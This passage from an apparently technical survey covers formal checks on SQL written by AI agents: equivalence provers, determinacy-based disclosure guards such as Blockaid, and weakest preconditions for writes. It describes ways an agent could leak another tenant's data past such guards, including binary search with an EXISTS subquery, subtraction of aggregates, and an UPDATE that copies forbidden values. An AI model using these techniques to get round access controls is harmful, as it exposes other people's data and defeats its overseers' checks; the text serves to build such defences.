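Counterexample finders limit the size of the tables, which turns an endless search into one that a solver can handle. *VeriEQL* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool of the same name that takes two queries, a schema with its constraints, and a maximum number of rows per table. The tool fills the tables with unknowns instead of data.

Take `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE amount > 60` and the same query with `>= 60`, and allow one row per table. The order has unknown values $(i, t, c, a)$ and the customer has unknown values $(j, u, e)$. Two further unknowns, $p$ and $q$, record whether the order and the customer exist at all. Slightly simplified, the solver receives the formula

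$$\big(p \rightarrow (q \wedge c = j)\big) \;\wedge\; p \;\wedge\; \big((a > 60) \neq (a \geq 60)\big)$$

The first part is the foreign key, which requires an existing order to have an existing customer. The rest requires the order to exist and to satisfy exactly one of the two conditions. Every solution has $a = 60$, and the solver fills in the other values to complete an instance with one order and one customer. A random test would include this borderline amount only by chance.

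If the formula has no solution, the queries agree on all instances up to the chosen size. Larger sizes soon take much longer to check, because VeriEQL creates new unknown rows for the result of every operation, and joining two tables of four rows produces sixteen. In *Demonstration of the VeriEQL Equivalence Checker for Complex SQL Queries* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2024), checking one equivalent pair from Calcite took 1 second for tables of up to four rows, about 20 seconds for seven and almost two minutes for nine.

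He et al. ran VeriEQL on 24,455 pairs of queries, most of them from LeetCode, a website with programming exercises. For 77% of the pairs, it either found a counterexample or showed that the queries agree on all tables up to some size. Zhao et al. report that, of 3,619 pairs VeriEQL refuted, 96% had a counterexample with fewer than three rows per table. This is limited evidence for the common view that most mistakes show up on tiny tables, because the count leaves out any difference that appears only on tables too large for VeriEQL to search.

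Polygon (2025) speeds up the search by trying restricted parts of VeriEQL's search space first. Ding and colleagues' SQLution instead replaces the encoding with U-expressions. If `orders` contains at most two different rows, $x_1$ and $x_2$, the endless sum in $f_1$ shrinks to two terms:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{2}\, [x_k.\text{amount} = a] \times [x_k.\text{tenant} = 7] \times \text{orders}(x_k)$$

The solver then searches for a row that appears a different number of times in the two queries' results. In a small hotel example with one row per table, this shortens the formula from 179 symbols to 26.

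U-expressions don't record how rows are sorted, so SQLution handles sorting separately. It replaces `LIMIT` with counting. For example, an order is among the three largest if fewer than three orders have a larger amount. If both queries sort their results, SQLution also looks for two rows that they return in opposite sequence.

Ding and colleagues compared the three tools on mistakes by DAIL-SQL, a system that uses a language model to translate questions into SQL. They paired its answers to the Spider benchmark with the reference answers, and 271 of these pairs were not equivalent. The table shows how many of them each tool refuted:

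| Rows per table, up to | VeriEQL | Polygon | SQLution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 105 | 191 |
| 2 | 79 | 138 | 257 |
| 3 | 81 | 140 | 265 |
| 4 | 81 | 140 | 269 |

The gap exists mainly because some tools support more SQL than others. Polygon can process only 162 of the 271 pairs, partly because it lacks `INTERSECT` and `EXCEPT`. Differences in how the tools count rows explain part of the remaining gap. SQLution's bound limits the number of distinct rows, each of which may occur any number of times, whereas the other two tools count every copy. This makes no difference for the shop's tables, whose keys rule out duplicates. On a second benchmark, SQLution refuted 110 of 127 pairs. The other 17 used features it doesn't support, such as window functions.

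The last two Spider pairs needed a bound of 10. Even simple queries can require large tables. These two conditions look for customers with many orders:

```
GROUP BY customer HAVING COUNT(*) > 1000
GROUP BY customer HAVING COUNT(*) > 1001
```

They differ only if some customer has exactly 1,001 orders, so a search up to four rows, or up to a thousand, finds nothing.

As with nested negation, no program can compute a large enough bound for every pair of SQL queries, because searching up to that bound would decide equivalence, which is impossible in general. Ding and colleagues prove that SQLution finds a counterexample if one exists within the given bound, provided it supports the queries and the solver can handle the formula.

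An "equivalent" result from these tools therefore does not always prove that two queries are equivalent. SQLution reports queries as equivalent when it finds no difference within its bound, and Ding and colleagues note that tools of this kind also give that answer by default when they run out of time. A guard should treat the result as "unknown" in both cases.

### The optimizer as a prover

Database companies have spent decades writing rules that turn one query into another with the same result. Narasayya and Chaudhuri, in *Leveraging Query Optimizers to Verify the Soundness of LLM-based Query Rewrites*, use the rules in Microsoft SQL Server as a prover. SQL Server has more than 325 of these rules, according to the slides for their 2026 talk of the same name.

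QO-Verify uses the optimizer to derive as many forms as it can from each of the two queries, then looks for a form that both have in common. Every rule the optimizer applies preserves the query's result, so one common form proves that the queries are equivalent. If it finds none, QO-Verify returns "unknown".

Suppose one query joins `customers` to `orders` and then adds `parcels`, while the other joins `orders` to `parcels` and then adds `customers`. One of the optimizer's rules swaps the two sides of a join, and another regroups a chain of joins. Applying these rules to the first query produces eight forms, including the second query exactly as written.

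The number of forms grows very fast with the number of tables, so the optimizer stores them compactly in a memo, a structure that groups equivalent pieces, without writing them all out. Both orders of the join of `customers` and `orders` belong to one group, and larger forms refer to that group without repeating its contents. QO-Verify starts with the groups for the two complete queries and looks for an operation that occurs in both. It then compares that operation's input groups, repeating the process down to the stored tables. Optimizers normally skip forms that look slow, but Narasayya and Chaudhuri turned this off. The median check took about 1.2 seconds.

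QO-Verify was tested on queries rewritten by GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5. The models were asked to speed up 118 real queries from four customers' databases and 224 queries from public benchmarks without changing the results. About 32% of the rewrites returned a different result from the original query on the database at hand. More than 3,100 returned the same result, and QO-Verify proved 37% of these equivalent. Both models are old, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes, but users would still need to know which rewrites are wrong.

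The proportion proved depended heavily on what the model was allowed to change:

| Instruction to the model | Rewrites proved equivalent |
|---|---|
| Only add hints for the optimizer | 95% |
| Move repeated parts into `WITH` clauses | 24% |
| Combine similar subqueries | 20% |
| No restriction | 8% |

A hint tells the optimizer how to run a query, for example which join method to use, without changing the query's meaning, so the 95% is little evidence of QO-Verify's ability to prove equivalence. The 8% is more relevant to agents that write SQL freely. None of these percentages is the share of equivalent rewrites that QO-Verify can prove, because some of the 3,100 rewrites may return different results from the original on other data, and a prover should not accept those.

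### Benchmarks and real queries

Narasayya and Chaudhuri report that QED proved none of the rewrites of real-world queries equivalent to the originals. In QED's own study, it had proved equivalence for 67% and 76% of the pairs in the two optimizer test suites.

One difference between the pairs is length. Queries in the test suites average between five and six operations, and each pair usually tests a single rule. In one of the four customer databases, the median query used 16 tables and the largest used 28. A single operation that a prover can't handle can make the proof fail. If a prover had a 95% chance of handling each operation, independently, it would handle every operation in a query 75% of the time for a query with 5.6 operations, but only 8% of the time for one with 50.

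That alone would not produce a score of zero, since the real-world rewrites made up about a third of the 3,100. In their slides, Narasayya and Chaudhuri blame a lack of support for aggregates, which can't be the whole explanation either, because QED can prove pairs with `SUM` as long as the proof doesn't depend on what `SUM` does. If they also gave QED the rewrites that only add hints, it failed to match queries with themselves, which requires hardly any reasoning. In that case it probably couldn't process the queries at all, perhaps because of syntax specific to SQL Server or automatic type conversions, which cause errors in QED. They don't break down the failures, so this remains a guess.

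QO-Verify avoids such problems because it uses the parser and rules of the database that will run the query. However, it can't prove a rewrite equivalent if the database's optimizer lacks a rule the proof needs. For example, one model made a real query 1.9 times as fast by replacing a join of two grouped subqueries with a single pass using window functions. QO-Verify returned "unknown" because SQL Server had no rule for this step. Developers can prove such a rule by hand once and add it to the optimizer, and QO-Verify will then accept other rewrites that rely on it.

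Microsoft researchers have since built the method into an extension for SQL Server Management Studio, a program that database administrators use daily. *Verified LLM-Based Query Rewriting for Microsoft SQL Server* (Lee, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The user enters a slow query, the improvement they want and a time limit. A language model proposes rewrites, and the extension runs only those that QO-Verify has proved equivalent to the original. In the paper's example, the original query took 20 seconds. The model proposed five rewrites. The extension ran two, and the second cut the running time by over 98%. The whole process took 78 seconds.

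This tool can safely reject any rewrite it can't prove equivalent, because the user still has the original query. If it discards a good rewrite, the user loses some speed. But when a guard rejects an agent's query, there may be no other query to run.

### The missing reference query

All these applications compare a query with a second one: the original for an optimizer, a model solution for a teacher, and a reference answer for a benchmark. An agent that receives a new question from the shop's staff has only the query it has just written. Having the model also write a proof doesn't solve this, because the proof would need a statement of what the query should do.

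For the row policy, however, a guard can make its own reference. It takes the agent's query, which returns complete rows of `orders`, and adds the condition `orders.tenant = 7`. If the query with the condition is equivalent to the one without it, the condition never removes anything, so every row that the agent's query returns belongs to tenant 7. In terms of U-expressions, the prover has to show that

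$$f(t) = f(t) \times [t.\text{tenant} = 7] \quad \text{for every row } t,$$

which means that $f(t)$ is 0 for all other tenants' rows. A counterexample finder can look for an instance on which such a row appears, and the guard can return that instance to the agent. Equivalence tools could thus extend the check for permitted rows to queries with outer joins, aggregates in subqueries or nested `NOT EXISTS`, where the homomorphism test doesn't apply. The guard could also simply run the filtered version, but if the two queries differ, the agent would get an answer to a question it didn't ask.

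Correctness is harder to check because nothing comparable to a policy is available. A counterexample finder can still help if the agent writes several versions of a query. Ding and colleagues gave SQLution sets of 100 queries and had it search for a single database on which the queries split into groups with different results. The search took a median of 95 milliseconds. With such a database, an agent could show the user two or three short results and ask which one they meant.

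### Nulls

A proof of equivalence concerns a mathematical model of SQL, and nulls are where simple models most often go wrong. Suppose the designers let `orders.customer` be null, for sales over the counter. This query should find customers who have never ordered:

```
SELECT id FROM customers
WHERE id NOT IN (SELECT customer FROM orders)
```

In SQL, comparing a value with null gives unknown, a third truth value besides true and false. If the orders belong to customer 20 and to null, the condition for customer 10 is `10 <> 20 AND 10 <> NULL`. The first half is true and the second is unknown, so the whole condition is unknown. `WHERE` keeps only rows for which the condition is true, so it drops customer 10 and every other customer. A single counter sale, recorded with a null customer, is therefore enough to make the query return no one. The `NOT EXISTS` version still returns customer 10,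 because its subquery finds no order for that customer.

The two versions are equivalent under the shop's original schema, where every column must hold a value. A tool that ignores nulls would give the right answer for that schema and the wrong one for the changed schema. VeriEQL represents every value as an ordinary value paired with a marker for null, and it follows SQL's rules for combining true, false and unknown. QED adds null to each data type as an extra element.

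Even specialists can overlook a null. Narasayya and Chaudhuri print a simplified rewrite of a benchmark query that reports total jewellery sales and the part sold under a promotion. The original sums the promoted sales in a separate subquery, while the rewrite scans all jewellery sales once and counts 0 for each sale without a promotion. If there were sales but none were promoted, the original returns null, because in SQL the sum of no rows is null, and the rewrite returns 0. The general rule they derive from this example uses null instead of 0, which avoids the problem. QO-Verify had returned "unknown" for the pair of queries.

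### The model and the engine

SQL also doesn't always specify a single result. If two orders tie for the largest amount, `ORDER BY amount DESC LIMIT 1` may return either. Two runs of the same query on the same data can then return different rows, so the query may not be equivalent even to itself. Ding and colleagues removed 37 of the 1,034 Spider pairs for this kind of ambiguity.

Integer limits can also make a proof wrong for a real database. One of their examples is a proof that the conditions `age > 18` and `age + 4 > 22` are equivalent, which is true of whole numbers in mathematics. In PostgreSQL, an ordinary integer column can hold values up to 2,147,483,647, and adding 4 to the largest value produces an error. Ages never get that large, but amounts or identifiers may.

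Databases differ in such details, so Zhao and colleagues let the user of VeriEQL choose between MySQL, MariaDB, Oracle and PostgreSQL. They also run every counterexample on real database systems to check that the results differ there too. On one counterexample, with one row in each of two tables, the rules of SQL say that one query should return a row containing null and the other should return nothing, but MySQL 8.0.32 returned nothing for both. MySQL's developers confirmed this as a serious bug.

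This test works for counterexamples because each one requires trying only one database. A proof of equivalence covers infinitely many databases, and a bug in the engine could make two equivalent queries behave differently on any of them. QO-Verify relies on SQL Server's own rules, which keeps it closer to the engine than other provers, but if one of those rules is wrong, it will accept the same wrong rewrites as the optimizer.

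## Deciding what a query's answer reveals

In an earlier example, a query returned only tenant 7's orders but revealed whether tenant 8 had one above 80. Here is such a query with a limit of a million:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE tenant = 7
AND EXISTS (SELECT * FROM orders AS b
  WHERE b.tenant = 8 AND b.amount > 1000000)
```

The query is contained in the row policy. But if tenant 7 has any orders, the agent can find the exact amount of tenant 8's largest order by repeating the query with other limits, halving the range each time. This takes about 31 queries if amounts are ordinary PostgreSQL integers. A disclosure policy therefore has to cover whatever the agent can work out from an answer.

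### Two instances with the same permitted data

Database theorists describe what a user may know as a set of views. The tenant 7 agent has two, which show tenant 7's rows of `orders` and of `customers`. A set of views $\mathbf{V}$ determines a query $Q$ if, for all permitted instances $I$ and $I'$,

$$\mathbf{V}(I) = \mathbf{V}(I') \quad \text{implies} \quad Q(I) = Q(I').$$

Nash, Segoufin and Vianu, in *Views and Queries*, call this property determinacy. If it holds, the contents of the views fix the answer, so the answer reveals nothing new. If it fails, there are two instances that look the same through the views but give different answers. For the query about the million, they can be as small as this:

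| | First instance | Second instance |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of order 1 (tenant 7) | 50 | 50 |
| Amount of order 2 (tenant 8) | 90 | 2,000,000 |
| Rows in the views | Order 1, customer 10 | Order 1, customer 10 |
| Result of the query | Nothing | Order 1 |

Determinacy also covers queries that don't return stored rows. For example, the views determine the number of tenant 7's orders, even though that number isn't stored as a row in any table.

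For the tenant policy, the guard can use the equivalence tools to test determinacy. It replaces every table in the query, including those in subqueries, with the view of that table. If the new query is equivalent to the original, the result depends only on permitted rows, so the views determine it. The converse also holds if deleting the other tenants' rows always leaves a permitted instance, which is true once the designers require an order and its customer to share a tenant. In the query about the million, the replacement means the subquery searches tenant 7's orders for an order of tenant 8. The new query therefore never returns anything, while the original sometimes does, so the guard rejects the original.

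### Policies for which no algorithm works

This test requires each view to show complete rows of a single table. Many policies hide columns or grant access through a join, which makes determinacy much harder to check. Nash and colleagues proved that determinacy is undecidable for unions of conjunctive queries, even when the set of views is fixed. Containment, by contrast, can be checked quickly when the policy is short and fixed.

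Their proof uses monoids, which are sets with an associative operation, such as multiplication, and an identity element. Given some equations of the form $x \cdot y = z$, no algorithm can decide whether two of the symbols must be equal in every finite monoid. The proof turns this into a question about a database with two switches and a table that stores the operation, with one row for each $x \cdot y = z$. The views show the table but not which switch is on. Each law the operation must satisfy, such as associativity, can be written as an equality between two queries. For each law, a view returns the result of one query when the first switch is on and of the other when the second is on. Two instances with the same table but different switches on therefore give the same view results only if the table satisfies the laws.

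The query $Q$ returns all pairs $(x, y)$ that satisfy the given equations if the second switch is on, but only the pairs with $x = y$ if the first is on. The two answers always agree if and only if the equations force $x$ and $y$ to be equal, so an algorithm that decides determinacy would solve the monoid problem.

Nash and colleagues left the case without unions open. Tomasz Gogacz and Jerzy Marcinkowski proved in *The Hunt for a Red Spider* (2015) that determinacy is undecidable for plain conjunctive queries too, if instances may be infinite. They proved the same for finite instances in *Red Spider Meets a Rainworm* (2016).

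### A stricter condition that is decidable

One difficulty is that views can together determine an answer that no single view always shows. Suppose the company keeps two lists of customer numbers, `vip` and `complaints`. One view shows `complaints`, another shows the two lists merged without labels, and a third shows `vip`, but only while there is at least one complaint. Together they determine the VIP list, because the third view shows it when there are complaints, and the merged list contains only VIPs when there are none.

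A stricter condition rules out such detours. Whenever the views show at least as much on $I'$ as on $I$, the query must also return at least as much on $I'$. The VIP list fails this test. If customers 10 and 20 are VIPs and nobody has complained, the merged list contains both. If only customer 10 is a VIP and customer 20 has complained, every view shows at least as much as before, but the VIP list loses customer 20.

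*On monotonic determinacy and rewritability for recursive queries and views* (Benedikt, Kikot and colleagues, 2020) reports that deciding this stricter condition is NP-complete for conjunctive queries and views. The condition holds exactly when one can write the query as a conjunctive query over the views. A check builds the canonical database of the query and runs the views on it. It then rebuilds the tables from the views' output, with new values for everything the views hide, and runs the query on the rebuilt tables.

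Suppose the views show tenant 7's orders in full but only the `id` and `tenant` of its customers. The agent asks for each order's `id` with the customer's email address. The views don't include that address, so the rebuilt customer has a new one, the query returns the wrong row, and the check rejects the query. If the agent asks only for the order's `id`, the rebuilt tables give the right row and the check accepts the query.

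Full determinacy is also decidable in some restricted cases. *A Decidable Case of Query Determinacy* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2024) proves this when each view filters one table and selects some of its columns, and the query uses no table twice. The conditions must belong to a logic that a solver can decide. Roughly, each row the query uses must appear in some view, and swapping it for any other row that looks the same in that view must not change the answer. With the views above, the condition `email LIKE 'a%'` fails, because a customer with the same `id` could have another address. The condition `email = email` passes, although a ban on mentioning the column would reject it. Zhang, Panda and colleagues call the result "still quite limited", because real policies often contain joins. It also doesn't cover the query about the million, which uses `orders` twice.

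### When the number of copies counts

These results assume set semantics. If duplicates count, an agent may learn more or less from the same queries. Suppose the policy lets an agent ask whether tenant 7 has any orders and whether any tenant does. If tenant 7 has some, both answers are yes and reveal nothing about other tenants. If the database returns match counts instead, the agent can subtract tenant 7's count from the total to learn how many orders the other tenants have.

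Keeping duplicate rows can also stop the views from determining a query's result. The earlier query joined tenant 7's orders to all orders with the same customer. The views determine its result under set semantics but not under bag semantics, because other tenants' rows affect the number of copies.

Kwiecień, Marcinkowski and Ostropolski-Nalewaja (2021), in *Determinacy of Real Conjunctive Queries. The Boolean Case*, studied queries without output columns, whose answer under bag semantics is the number of matches. They proved that determinacy is decidable for such conjunctive queries but undecidable for unions of them. Under set semantics, determinacy is decidable even for the unions. They left open the case of conjunctive queries with output columns, which includes most queries an agent writes.

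### Blockaid

*Blockaid* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2022) sits between a web application and its database and tests determinacy for each query the application sends. Developers write the policy as SQL views with a placeholder for the current user, and the application still queries the original tables. Blockaid either passes a query on unchanged or blocks it with an error, so a user never gets an answer with rows silently missing.

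Many permissions depend on the data. Suppose the policy lets tenant 7 see its own orders and the details of every customer who has ordered from it:

```
SELECT customers.* FROM customers
JOIN orders ON orders.customer = customers.id
WHERE orders.tenant = 7
```

If the agent first asks for customer 10's email address, Blockaid has to block the query, because on some instances customer 10 never ordered from tenant 7. If the agent first reads order 1 and sees that it belongs to tenant 7 and customer 10, only instances with that order remain possible, and the view shows the address on all of them.

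Blockaid therefore adds the session's earlier queries $Q_1, \dots, Q_n$ and their answers $O_1, \dots, O_n$ to the definition. It allows a new query $Q$ if $Q(I) = Q(I')$ for all permitted instances $I$ and $I'$ with

$$\mathbf{V}(I) = \mathbf{V}(I') \quad \text{and} \quad Q_i(I) = Q_i(I') = O_i \;\text{ for every } i.$$

The check happens before each query runs, but it needs the session's history as well as the query text and the schema. Blockaid never looks up a permission itself. If it did, it would have to use only lookups that the views determine, since a decision based on hidden data could reveal something about that data. The Blockaid paper also proves that no system can safely allow more if it decides from the query and the history alone and has no control over what the application does with the data. Assuming no such control is reasonable for an agent too, because the model reads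 everything its queries return.

The extended property is also undecidable, so Blockaid passes it to SMT solvers and related provers. The formula describes two versions of the database that agree on the views and match the recorded answers but give different results for the new query. If a solver shows that no such pair exists, the query is safe. In practice, Blockaid tests the stricter, one-sided condition because solvers handle it faster. It runs three solvers in eight configurations at once and uses the first decision. If none finishes within five seconds, it blocks the query, just as it blocks an unsafe one.

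Blockaid supports only part of SQL and replaces some queries with others that reveal at least as much. For example, it treats `SUM(amount)` as a request for every individual amount. These replacements can make Blockaid block a safe query but not allow an unsafe one. Blockaid doesn't support `GROUP BY` or `EXISTS`, which agents often use, although developers can rephrase or approximate such queries. It also assumes set semantics, but the prototype doesn't verify that a query returns no duplicates. The Blockaid paper reports a manual check of this for its test applications, but nobody could do the same for an agent's queries.

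### Caching decisions

A solver often takes hundreds of milliseconds per query, and a web page may send dozens of queries. Storing past decisions helps little, because most queries contain a particular user or order number. When Blockaid allows a query, it therefore generalizes the decision into a template. It removes the earlier answers that the proof didn't use, replaces the constants with variables, and looks for a small set of equalities between the variables that still makes the query safe. In the example, the template would let any tenant $x$ read the email address of any customer $y$ once a query has shown that $x$ has an order from $y$. Blockaid searches for the template on tables with only a few rows, then uses the solvers to prove it for tables of any size before storing it.

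Zhang and colleagues tested Blockaid on the social network diaspora\*, the shop software Spree and the course manager Autolab. The policies had 108, 84 and 57 views, and the authors changed between 19 and 96 lines of each application. One of them needed about a month to write the policy for Spree, mostly to work out what the application was meant to allow. They measured five pages per application. With cached decisions, Blockaid added 2% to 12% to the median loading time, but without the cache one page, Spree's order summary, took over 200 times as long:

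| Page | Without Blockaid | With cached decisions | With no cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| diaspora\*: a simple post | 169 ms | 174 ms | 2.5 s |
| Spree: an earlier order | 164 ms | 173 ms | 39 s |
| Autolab: grades of 51 students | 474 ms | 504 ms | 72 s |

Every query on these pages complied with the policy, and Blockaid blocked none of them. That is encouraging, but the applications had been adapted to Blockaid beforehand.

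An agent would probably benefit less from the cache than an application does, because it writes new kinds of queries instead of repeating a fixed set. It may also need the cache less, since checking 13 queries at a few hundred milliseconds each adds only a few seconds to a task. The history is a bigger problem, because Blockaid assumes that the recorded answers stay true until it deletes them at the end of each web request. An agent's session may last for hours, and in that time someone could delete the order that a permission depends on.

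### Inference from many permitted answers

If the views determine each of several answers, they also determine all of them together, so an agent can't get around a determinacy check by splitting a forbidden request into harmless parts. Checking queries one at a time fails, however, when the policy lists what users may not see instead of what they may see. Suppose tenant 7's staff may see sales totals but not what any one customer spent. The agent asks for the total of all orders and gets 5,000, then asks for the total without customer 10 and gets 4,950. The policy allows both totals, but the difference between them shows that customer 10 spent 50.

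A guard could treat the past answers as views and test whether they determine the secret, a use that Nash and colleagues mention. But a failed attempt to prove determinacy would not show that the next answer is safe. To show that the answers do not determine the secret, the guard would need two database instances that agree on all the answers but differ in the secret. Even then, the answers could leak part of the secret, for example by narrowing customer 10's spending to between 49 and 51.

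Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SAFENLIDB*, left the judgement to a language model. They trained small models to read a secrecy rule in plain English, the conversation so far and the new question, and then either write SQL or refuse. They tested them on SecureSQL, an existing benchmark with 932 samples, and on their own ShieldSQL, which has 540 conversations and nine kinds of attack, including subtraction attacks like the one above. The table shows how often each model correctly judged whether answering was safe:

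| Model | SecureSQL | ShieldSQL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before training | 54.9% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, after training | 64.4% | 84.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.2% | 79.1% |

ShieldSQL was generated with the same method as the training data and then refined by hand, so the smaller gain on SecureSQL is probably a better indication of how much the training helps against new attacks. Even on ShieldSQL, the trained model missed a fifth of the attacks that infer a secret from aggregates, and it refused about 16% of the safe conversations. Most of the other methods tested got worse as conversations grew longer. All these models are old, and current ones would probably do better. But a model's judgement doesn't prove that a query is safe, and an attacker can keep rephrasing the questions until one gets through.

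### Differential privacy

Differential privacy takes a different approach and limits how much any answer can depend on a single row. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. The system adds random noise to each statistic, so that every result is almost as likely with a given row as without it. For any two instances $I$ and $I'$ that differ in one row, and any set $S$ of possible results, the noisy answer $M$ must satisfy

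$$\Pr[M(I) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(I') \in S].$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more protection and needs more noise.

Part of the work can happen before execution. An analyzer computes an upper bound on the query's sensitivity $\Delta$, the most that one row can change the exact answer, from the query and the constraints. For a count of orders, $\Delta$ is 1. For a sum of amounts, there is no bound unless a constraint limits the amounts or the query caps them. If they lie between 0 and 1,000, $\Delta$ is 1,000. A join can multiply the effect of a row. An order with 40 parcels appears 40 times when the agent joins `orders` to `parcels`, so the analyzer also needs a limit on parcels per order. To protect everything about a customer, it also needs a limit on orders per customer.

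No algorithm can compute the exact sensitivity of every SQL query, because it could then also decide whether a query with nested negation ever returns a row, which is undecidable. An upper bound is enough to protect privacy, though, and a loose one only makes the answer less accurate.

At runtime, the system computes the exact answer and adds noise, typically from a Laplace distribution with scale $\Delta/\varepsilon$, which is also the average size of the error. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a count of orders is off by 10 on average and a sum of capped amounts by 10,000. An error of 10,000 easily hides the 50 that customer 10 spent, but it also makes a sales total of 5,000 useless.

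The system also limits the total $\varepsilon$ to a budget, because the values add up over successive answers. A budget of 1 allows ten queries at 0.1 each, so an agent that sends 13 queries per task would run out during its first task. Differential privacy is therefore best suited to a few statistics over many rows. If the shop's staff ask for the amount of order 1, they need the exact number, so the agent has to get it under a policy on rows. The database can also enforce such a policy at runtime, through row-level security or Summers and Wu's rules on how a query may combine rows.

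## Checking writes and sequences of writes

An agent's write can break a rule that the database has always satisfied, or alter another tenant's rows. A check on a write therefore has to compare the database instance before the write with the one after it.

### Weakest preconditions

Suppose the company adds a table `cards` for gift cards, with the columns `id`, `owner` and `balance`. The owner is a customer, who may have several cards, and no balance may be negative. A rule like this, which should hold before and after every write, is an invariant. The agent wants to charge customer 10:

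```
UPDATE cards SET balance = balance - 50 WHERE owner = 10
```

The weakest precondition of a write $u$ for a rule $C$ is the least demanding condition on the database before the write that guarantees $C$ after it. If $u(I)$ is the instance that the write produces from $I$, then

$$\text{wp}(u, C) \text{ is true on } I \quad \text{if and only if} \quad C \text{ is true on } u(I).$$

To compute it, one puts the new values into the rule. A card of customer 10 with balance $b$ has $b - 50$ after the write, and all other cards keep their balance. The rule therefore holds afterwards exactly if every card with owner $o$ and balance $b$ satisfies

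$$(o = 10 \rightarrow b - 50 \ge 0) \;\wedge\; (o \neq 10 \rightarrow b \ge 0).$$

If the rule holds before the write, the part about other customers' cards is already true, so the only remaining condition is that each of customer 10's balances must be at least 50. Aït-Bouziad, Guessarian and Vieille also assume that the rule holds before the update in *Automatic Generation of Simplified Weakest Preconditions for Integrity Constraint Verification*.

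A check can find this formula before execution, because the formula depends only on the write and the rule. Whether it is true depends on the data. It is true if customer 10 has cards with 80 and 60, and false if one of the cards has only 30. A runtime control can evaluate the formula on the live data.

A check can accept the write without looking at the data only if it can prove that the rule implies the precondition on every instance. The implication fails here because a card with owner 10 and a balance of 30 is a counterexample. If the agent adds `AND balance >= 50` to its condition, the implication holds and the check can accept the write. But the new version silently skips cards with a balance below 50, which may not be what the user wanted.

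For this rule, the designers could also declare `CHECK (balance >= 0)`, and the database would refuse any write that breaks it. Most systems let such a declaration refer to only one row, so a rule that compares an order with all its refunds needs another kind of check.

### Which writes have a precondition

Michael Benedikt, Timothy Griffin and Leonid Libkin studied in the 1990s which writes have weakest preconditions in first-order logic. Substitution works whenever a first-order query over the old tables defines the new contents of each table. After a `DELETE`, for example, `orders` contains the old rows that don't meet the deletion condition, so substitution replaces every mention of `orders` in the rule with the query that selects those rows. This method covers `INSERT`, `UPDATE` and `DELETE`, including statements with joins, nested `NOT EXISTS` and ordinary functions such as subtraction.

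A recursive write can have a weakest precondition that first-order logic can't express. Suppose a table `links` records who referred whom, and a write adds a row linking the first customer in every chain of referrals to the last. The rule is that, after the write, the table must have a row from every customer in it to every other. The weakest precondition is then that a chain leads from every customer to every other, which is beyond first-order logic. Benedikt, Griffin and Libkin proved that the problem remains even if the logic can also count or use any computable functions. A precondition written in recursive SQL would still work, but it would be harder to analyse.

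Even when the precondition is easy to compute, it can be impossible to decide whether the rule implies it. Take the two original tables, the write `DELETE FROM orders`, and the rule "$\varphi$ is true and there is at least one order", where $\varphi$ is any first-order sentence about `orders`. The rule is always false after the write, so its weakest precondition is "false". The write therefore preserves the rule only if no instance satisfies the rule, which means that $\varphi$ is false on every instance with an order. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can decide that for every $\varphi$. So it is undecidable whether a write preserves a first-order rule, even when the write is this deletion.

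### Writes that a check can decide

Most rules in real schemas are much simpler than $\varphi$. Many forbid a certain combination of rows, such as one row with a negative balance or two rows with the same key. Suppose a write changes or deletes rows, and its effect on each row depends only on that row. If it breaks a rule that forbids a combination of $k$ rows, it still breaks the rule when we remove all other rows from the instance, except for a few that foreign keys may require. A counterexample therefore needs only about $k$ rows, and an SMT solver can search for one if the conditions use simple arithmetic. For `UPDATE orders SET id = 5 WHERE tenant = 7`, the solver would find two orders of tenant 7 that end up with the same `id`.

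*On the automated verification of web applications with embedded SQL* (2016) describes a tool that verifies whole programs. Developers give each function a precondition and a postcondition. The tool computes the weakest precondition of the postcondition and tests whether the declared precondition implies it. The test always gives an answer because every formula stays within two-variable logic, a part of first-order logic in which a formula can use only two variables, though it may reuse them. If such a formula is true on some structure, it is true on one of limited size, which makes the logic decidable. The restriction is severe, since two variables are not enough to express that each card has only one owner.

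That paper's running example is a program that lets people subscribe to or unsubscribe from a newsletter, then confirm with a code. If someone asks to unsubscribe before confirming a subscription, the old code should have no effect and the new one should delete the request. The tool found an error in the program using only three confirmation codes. The user has to choose that number by hand, but the rest of the database can be any size because the program can reuse codes.

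### Writes that leave a view unchanged

The tenant policy also requires that a write leave other tenants' rows alone. For `orders`, these rows are the result of `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE tenant <> 7`, so the question is whether the write can change that result. Researchers have studied such questions since the 1980s, among them Elkan (1990), in *Independence of Logic Database Queries and Updates*. A query $Q$ is independent of an update $u$ if

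$$Q(u(I)) = Q(I) \quad \text{for every permitted instance } I.$$

Levy and Sagiv, in *Queries Independent of Updates* (1993), reduced independence to equivalence. For a deletion, one replaces `orders` in the query with the rows that remain, and tests whether the new query is equivalent to the original. Consider two deletions:

```
DELETE FROM orders WHERE tenant = 7 AND amount < 60
DELETE FROM orders WHERE customer = 10
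```

The deletion by tenant and amount adds the condition `NOT (tenant = 7 AND amount < 60)` to the query. Every row of another tenant meets that condition, so the write passes the check. The deletion by customer fails the check because the schema allows an order of tenant 8 to belong to customer 10.

For an insertion, a check can substitute the new row's values into the query's condition. An order with an amount of 40 can't affect a view of orders above 60, whatever the other tables contain. An update removes an old row and inserts a new one, so the check has to consider both. `UPDATE orders SET tenant = 8 WHERE tenant = 7 AND id = 1` has the right filter, but it puts a row into tenant 8's data.

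Independence is undecidable for SQL as a whole because equivalence is. Levy and Sagiv used decidable cases of equivalence to obtain tests that are sufficient for independence and sometimes also necessary. A guard that relies on earlier answers, as Blockaid does, could also run such tests after each write, keeping the answers the tests show to be independent of the write and discarding the others.

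Independence doesn't prevent a write from copying forbidden data:

```
UPDATE orders SET amount =
  (SELECT MAX(amount) FROM orders WHERE tenant = 8)
WHERE tenant = 7 AND id = 1
```

This write changes only tenant 7's order, but the agent can then read tenant 8's largest amount from that order. The guard has to apply the disclosure check to the values that a write stores and to the conditions that decide which rows it changes.

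### Cascades, triggers and row counts

A write can also change rows through the schema. If the designers declare `orders.customer` with `ON DELETE CASCADE`, deleting a customer also deletes that customer's orders. The agent runs

```
DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 10 AND tenant = 7
```

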